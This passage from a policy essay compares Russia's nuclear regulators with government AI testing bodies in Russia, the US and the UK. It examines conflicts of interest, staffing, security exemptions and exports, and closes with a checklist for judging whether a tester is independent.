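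The evidence is too weak to conclude that Sberbank removed the stricter provisions. The Alliance was advertising its influence, which companies often exaggerate. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council of legal experts had criticised the first draft, so bad drafting may explain some of the cuts. Consulting developers is also sensible, because they know which tests are practical. But the ministry needs its own engineers to judge whether a developer's objection is practical or commercial.

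### Developers who pay more than the tester

Low pay made it hard for Rostekhnadzor to recruit nuclear specialists. Government AI testing bodies compete with richer employers, and their jobs may be less secure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the United States and gave up his Anthropic shares to run the government's testing centre in April 2026. He lost the job after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His experience may discourage other researchers from leaving industry for government.

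A tester without enough specialists may have to borrow them from the companies it examines. The Russian ministry hoped to use companies' expertise in filtering their own models and planned to write the benchmarks, or sets of test questions, with business, according to the news site CNews (2026). In the United States, the private company Scale AI built a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the government centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a non-voting 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025.

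Some people will accept less money for work they think important. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. A small tester can also commission outside work safely if it has staff who can criticise the results and adds its own questions that developers have not seen.

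### Security work outside civilian oversight

Russia's nuclear regulator lost its role in military work in 1995 and had no evident part in investigating the Nyonoksa explosion. AI laws can create a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) notes that Russia, the United States, China and Ukraine all publish little about military AI.

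Suppose an army connects a chatbot's underlying model to software that proposes targets. Civilian testers may have examined the chatbot thoroughly without learning how often the military version mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. If only the developer and the army can check this, both have reasons to accept the system.

A state can let some civilians test a weapon while keeping its weaknesses secret from the public, since publishing them would help an enemy. According to the US centre, then called CAISI, its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Security exemptions may also matter less in AI than in nuclear work, because civil and military systems often use the same model, and a fault that civilian testers find in one may exist in the other.

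### A tester that is moved or renamed

In March 2004 Gosatomnadzor kept its legal mandate but lost its power to write rules and came under the industry's minister. Something similar can happen in AI. The Biden administration, for example, founded the American testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

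Its main work stayed largely the same after it was renamed. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months after his appointment, and Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason.

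ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. Two anonymous former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, as direct access to Yeltsin sometimes helped Gosatomnadzor.

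Unlike Gosatomnadzor, CAISI never had a regulator's powers to lose. Companies give it their models voluntarily, and nobody has to act on its findings. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome and that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more.

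The centre's parent department, Commerce, also promotes AI. Its mission is economic growth, and since 2025 it has run a programme to help American companies export AI. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national effort to accelerate AI innovation. Members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments. Energy has relevant expertise, but its supercomputing agreement with AI companies would give it interests of its own.

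The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a department that promotes AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has no direct regulatory powers. But it seems more effective than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer reported that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for new models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

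Money probably explains part of the difference. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one. Transformer includes part of a loan and puts it at $15 million, with Britain spending almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has good access to government, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

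The British case suggests that a tester can do good work inside a promotional department if ministers want it to, but those ministers may leave or change their minds. The institute has not yet had to block a British state champion's model, so nobody knows how it would fare in such a dispute.

### Exports

Rosatom's sales abroad gave it a reason to reject any blame for the ruthenium cloud. Selling AI abroad is also a state aim in Russia. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, Article 2 of the AI law lists promoting AI overseas among its goals, and Article 12 makes it part of Russia's international AI policy. Sberbank is seeking buyers in Asia, Africa, Oceania and Latin America, where some governments would like a national AI system but lack the money to develop one.

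If a Russian laboratory found that a version of GigaChat for foreign tax offices leaked personal data, a public warning would protect taxpayers but might also lose Sberbank the sale and embarrass the ministry that certified the model. The ministry could keep the finding private until Sberbank fixed the fault, and foreign buyers might never hear of it.

Exports can also encourage independent testing, because a careful buyer trusts an outside certificate more than the seller's own claims. This argument is strongest when the buyer can judge the certificate. A country that orders a Russian reactor needs its own nuclear regulator, but a tax office buying a chatbot may have nobody able to test it. Vedyakhin has admitted that Sberbank's first systems abroad may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models. He was more candid than many sellers, but he was talking about performance, not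 safety.

### Private laboratories and voluntary promises

Private AI companies also have this conflict of interest. A laboratory facing a launch date has much the same incentive as Rosatom's managers facing a reactor's start date. OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and publish their own accounts of the risks. They may also invite outside testers, but they usually control the testers' access.

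The White House accord of September 2026 did little to change this. Leading American AI companies promised to police themselves, but the accord is voluntary, and in November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Voluntary promises can improve safety when a company intends to keep them anyway, but they give outsiders little help when keeping them becomes expensive.

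State ownership can make the problem worse by removing the government as a possible opponent of the company. A government with no stake in a private laboratory can fine it without losing its own dividends or admitting that its own project failed. The difference may be small, though, if ministers think their country's future depends on the laboratory.

### Arguments for and against state-led AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for state leadership in AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that start-ups could not protect the most powerful models from foreign intelligence services, and expected the American government to take charge of developing these models. He also thought a clear lead over rivals would leave time for safety work, which companies racing one another would skip.

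A single national project could reduce commercial racing, since it would have no domestic competitors to lose customers to. But it could strengthen racing between countries. Vedyakhin's "nuclear club" gives governments a reason to hurry even if they have only one developer. The security argument is also uncertain. If Filonov was right, state ownership did not stop insider thefts in Russia's nuclear sector in the 1990s.

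In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar thought it unclear whether merging Western projects would reduce racing or improve security. They tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. That concentration matters for oversight because, if the only project belongs to the government, a government tester that wants to delay it has to defy its own employer, and no rival laboratory's engineers can say that the tester is right.

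Kiselev (2026), writing for Carnegie Politika, makes a different argument against concentrated power, that a country ruled by a small circle always ends up with technological stagnation. Russia's AI sector seems to fit, but sanctions make it hard to tell whether concentrated power is the cause. The Atlantic Council cites a report that Russian imports of graphics processors and similar chips were 84 per cent below pre-war levels in 2024. Rosatom leads the world in reactor exports, which is a counterexample to a simple version of Kiselev's claim. But it sells a mature technology, and a state champion may do worse where the product changes every few months.

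Sberbank does not always get its way either. On 17 July 2026 Gref spoke to the upper house of parliament about the promise of AI. Senators appreciated the lecture but focused on AI's flaws, including a possible tendency towards war crimes, according to Kommersant's *Я ему про Anthropic, а он мне про Palantir* (2026) (I talk to him about Anthropic, and he talks to me about Palantir). They still approved the AI law that day, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports. Earlier that month Vedyakhin had publicly asked the central bank, which could refuse, to ease its limits on AI investment, the news site Gazeta.ru (2026) reported.

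### Where reactors and AI models differ

Russia's regulator can license and inspect each of the country's few dozen power reactors at a fixed site, but an AI model is a file that somebody can copy, change and run in another country. The Russian law's threshold of a billion parameters is low enough to include models that run on a phone. No regulator could license every version of these models, so an AI tester has to choose which ones to examine closely.

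AI models also change faster than reactors, so a test may be out of date after the model's next update, whereas a reactor licence can run for ten years. Alexei Borshchov, a Russian AI specialist quoted by CNews, suggested recording the model version and test settings so that others could repeat the result. The record would at least show which version passed the test.

Nuclear engineers can also state many safety limits as exact numbers, such as the maximum temperature in the American cooling rule of 1973. Nobody has a comparable number for a language model. A tester can report that a model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, but the result depends heavily on who wrote them. A developer or a minister can therefore more easily dispute an unwelcome finding.

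AI is in one way easier for outsiders to check than a nuclear site, because anyone with access to a public chatbot can question it. Researchers abroad had to infer what happened at Mayak from air filters. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer queries at all. Outsiders can't run such tests on models that a developer or an army uses only internally.

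Customers can also switch AI models more easily than they can replace a power station, but governments can limit that choice. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that Russia may require sovereign or national models in certain cases, with a transition until September 2032 for many existing systems. Sberbank and Yandex would then face less competition where the state most needs reliable systems.

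AI has no equivalent of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest. It calls for independent and impartial oversight, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties need not apply it to national security. It does not require states to separate AI testing from promotion. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022. Critics of an AI tester therefore have to argue from general principles rather than cite a commitment that Russia made, as critics of Rostekhnadzor can.

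### Questions for a proposed AI body

A new body's statute and budget provide some of the evidence about it before it begins work. The rest comes from its decisions, especially those that cost the favoured developer money.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can it delay or stop a release? | A legal power with written criteria, and a case in which it used the power against the champion | Access that the developer can withdraw |
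| Who can remove its head? | A fixed term, with dismissal only for a stated cause | A director who leaves within days without a public explanation |
| Who writes the tests? | Its own staff, with some questions kept secret from developers | Only the companies under test, or firms they partly own |
| Can it publish without permission? | Critical reports on domestic models | Reports that suddenly stop |
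| What can it see after an accident? | Original logs, the model itself and the engineers involved | Only the developer's summary |
| Who checks security work? | Cleared specialists outside both the developer and the military customer | Only the developer and its customer |
| Does its parent body promote AI? | A separate budget and no sales targets | A tester who joins export delegations |
| Has it kept its strength after a move? | As many specialists, reports and refusals two years later | The same mandate but fewer decisions |

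A tester's power to stop a release and its right to see original records matter most, because without them a developer can ignore the tester or mislead it. The power to stop a release also needs written criteria. Otherwise, a government could use the tester to punish a company it dislikes.

The British institute does good technical work but cannot stop a release. The American centre cannot stop one either, and it has lost its freedom to publish. Russia's proposed check would have some force, because a model that failed it could not be classed as sovereign or national, but the ministry that would decide also promotes the industry.

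Market participants who spoke to Vedomosti wanted competing laboratories, a right of appeal and a public register of conclusions. A register would be a simple improvement, because outsiders could see how often the laboratories found fault. The rules on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027. If Sberbank submits GigaChat, a published opinion that lists faults and requires the bank to correct them would be better evidence of independence than anything in the law.
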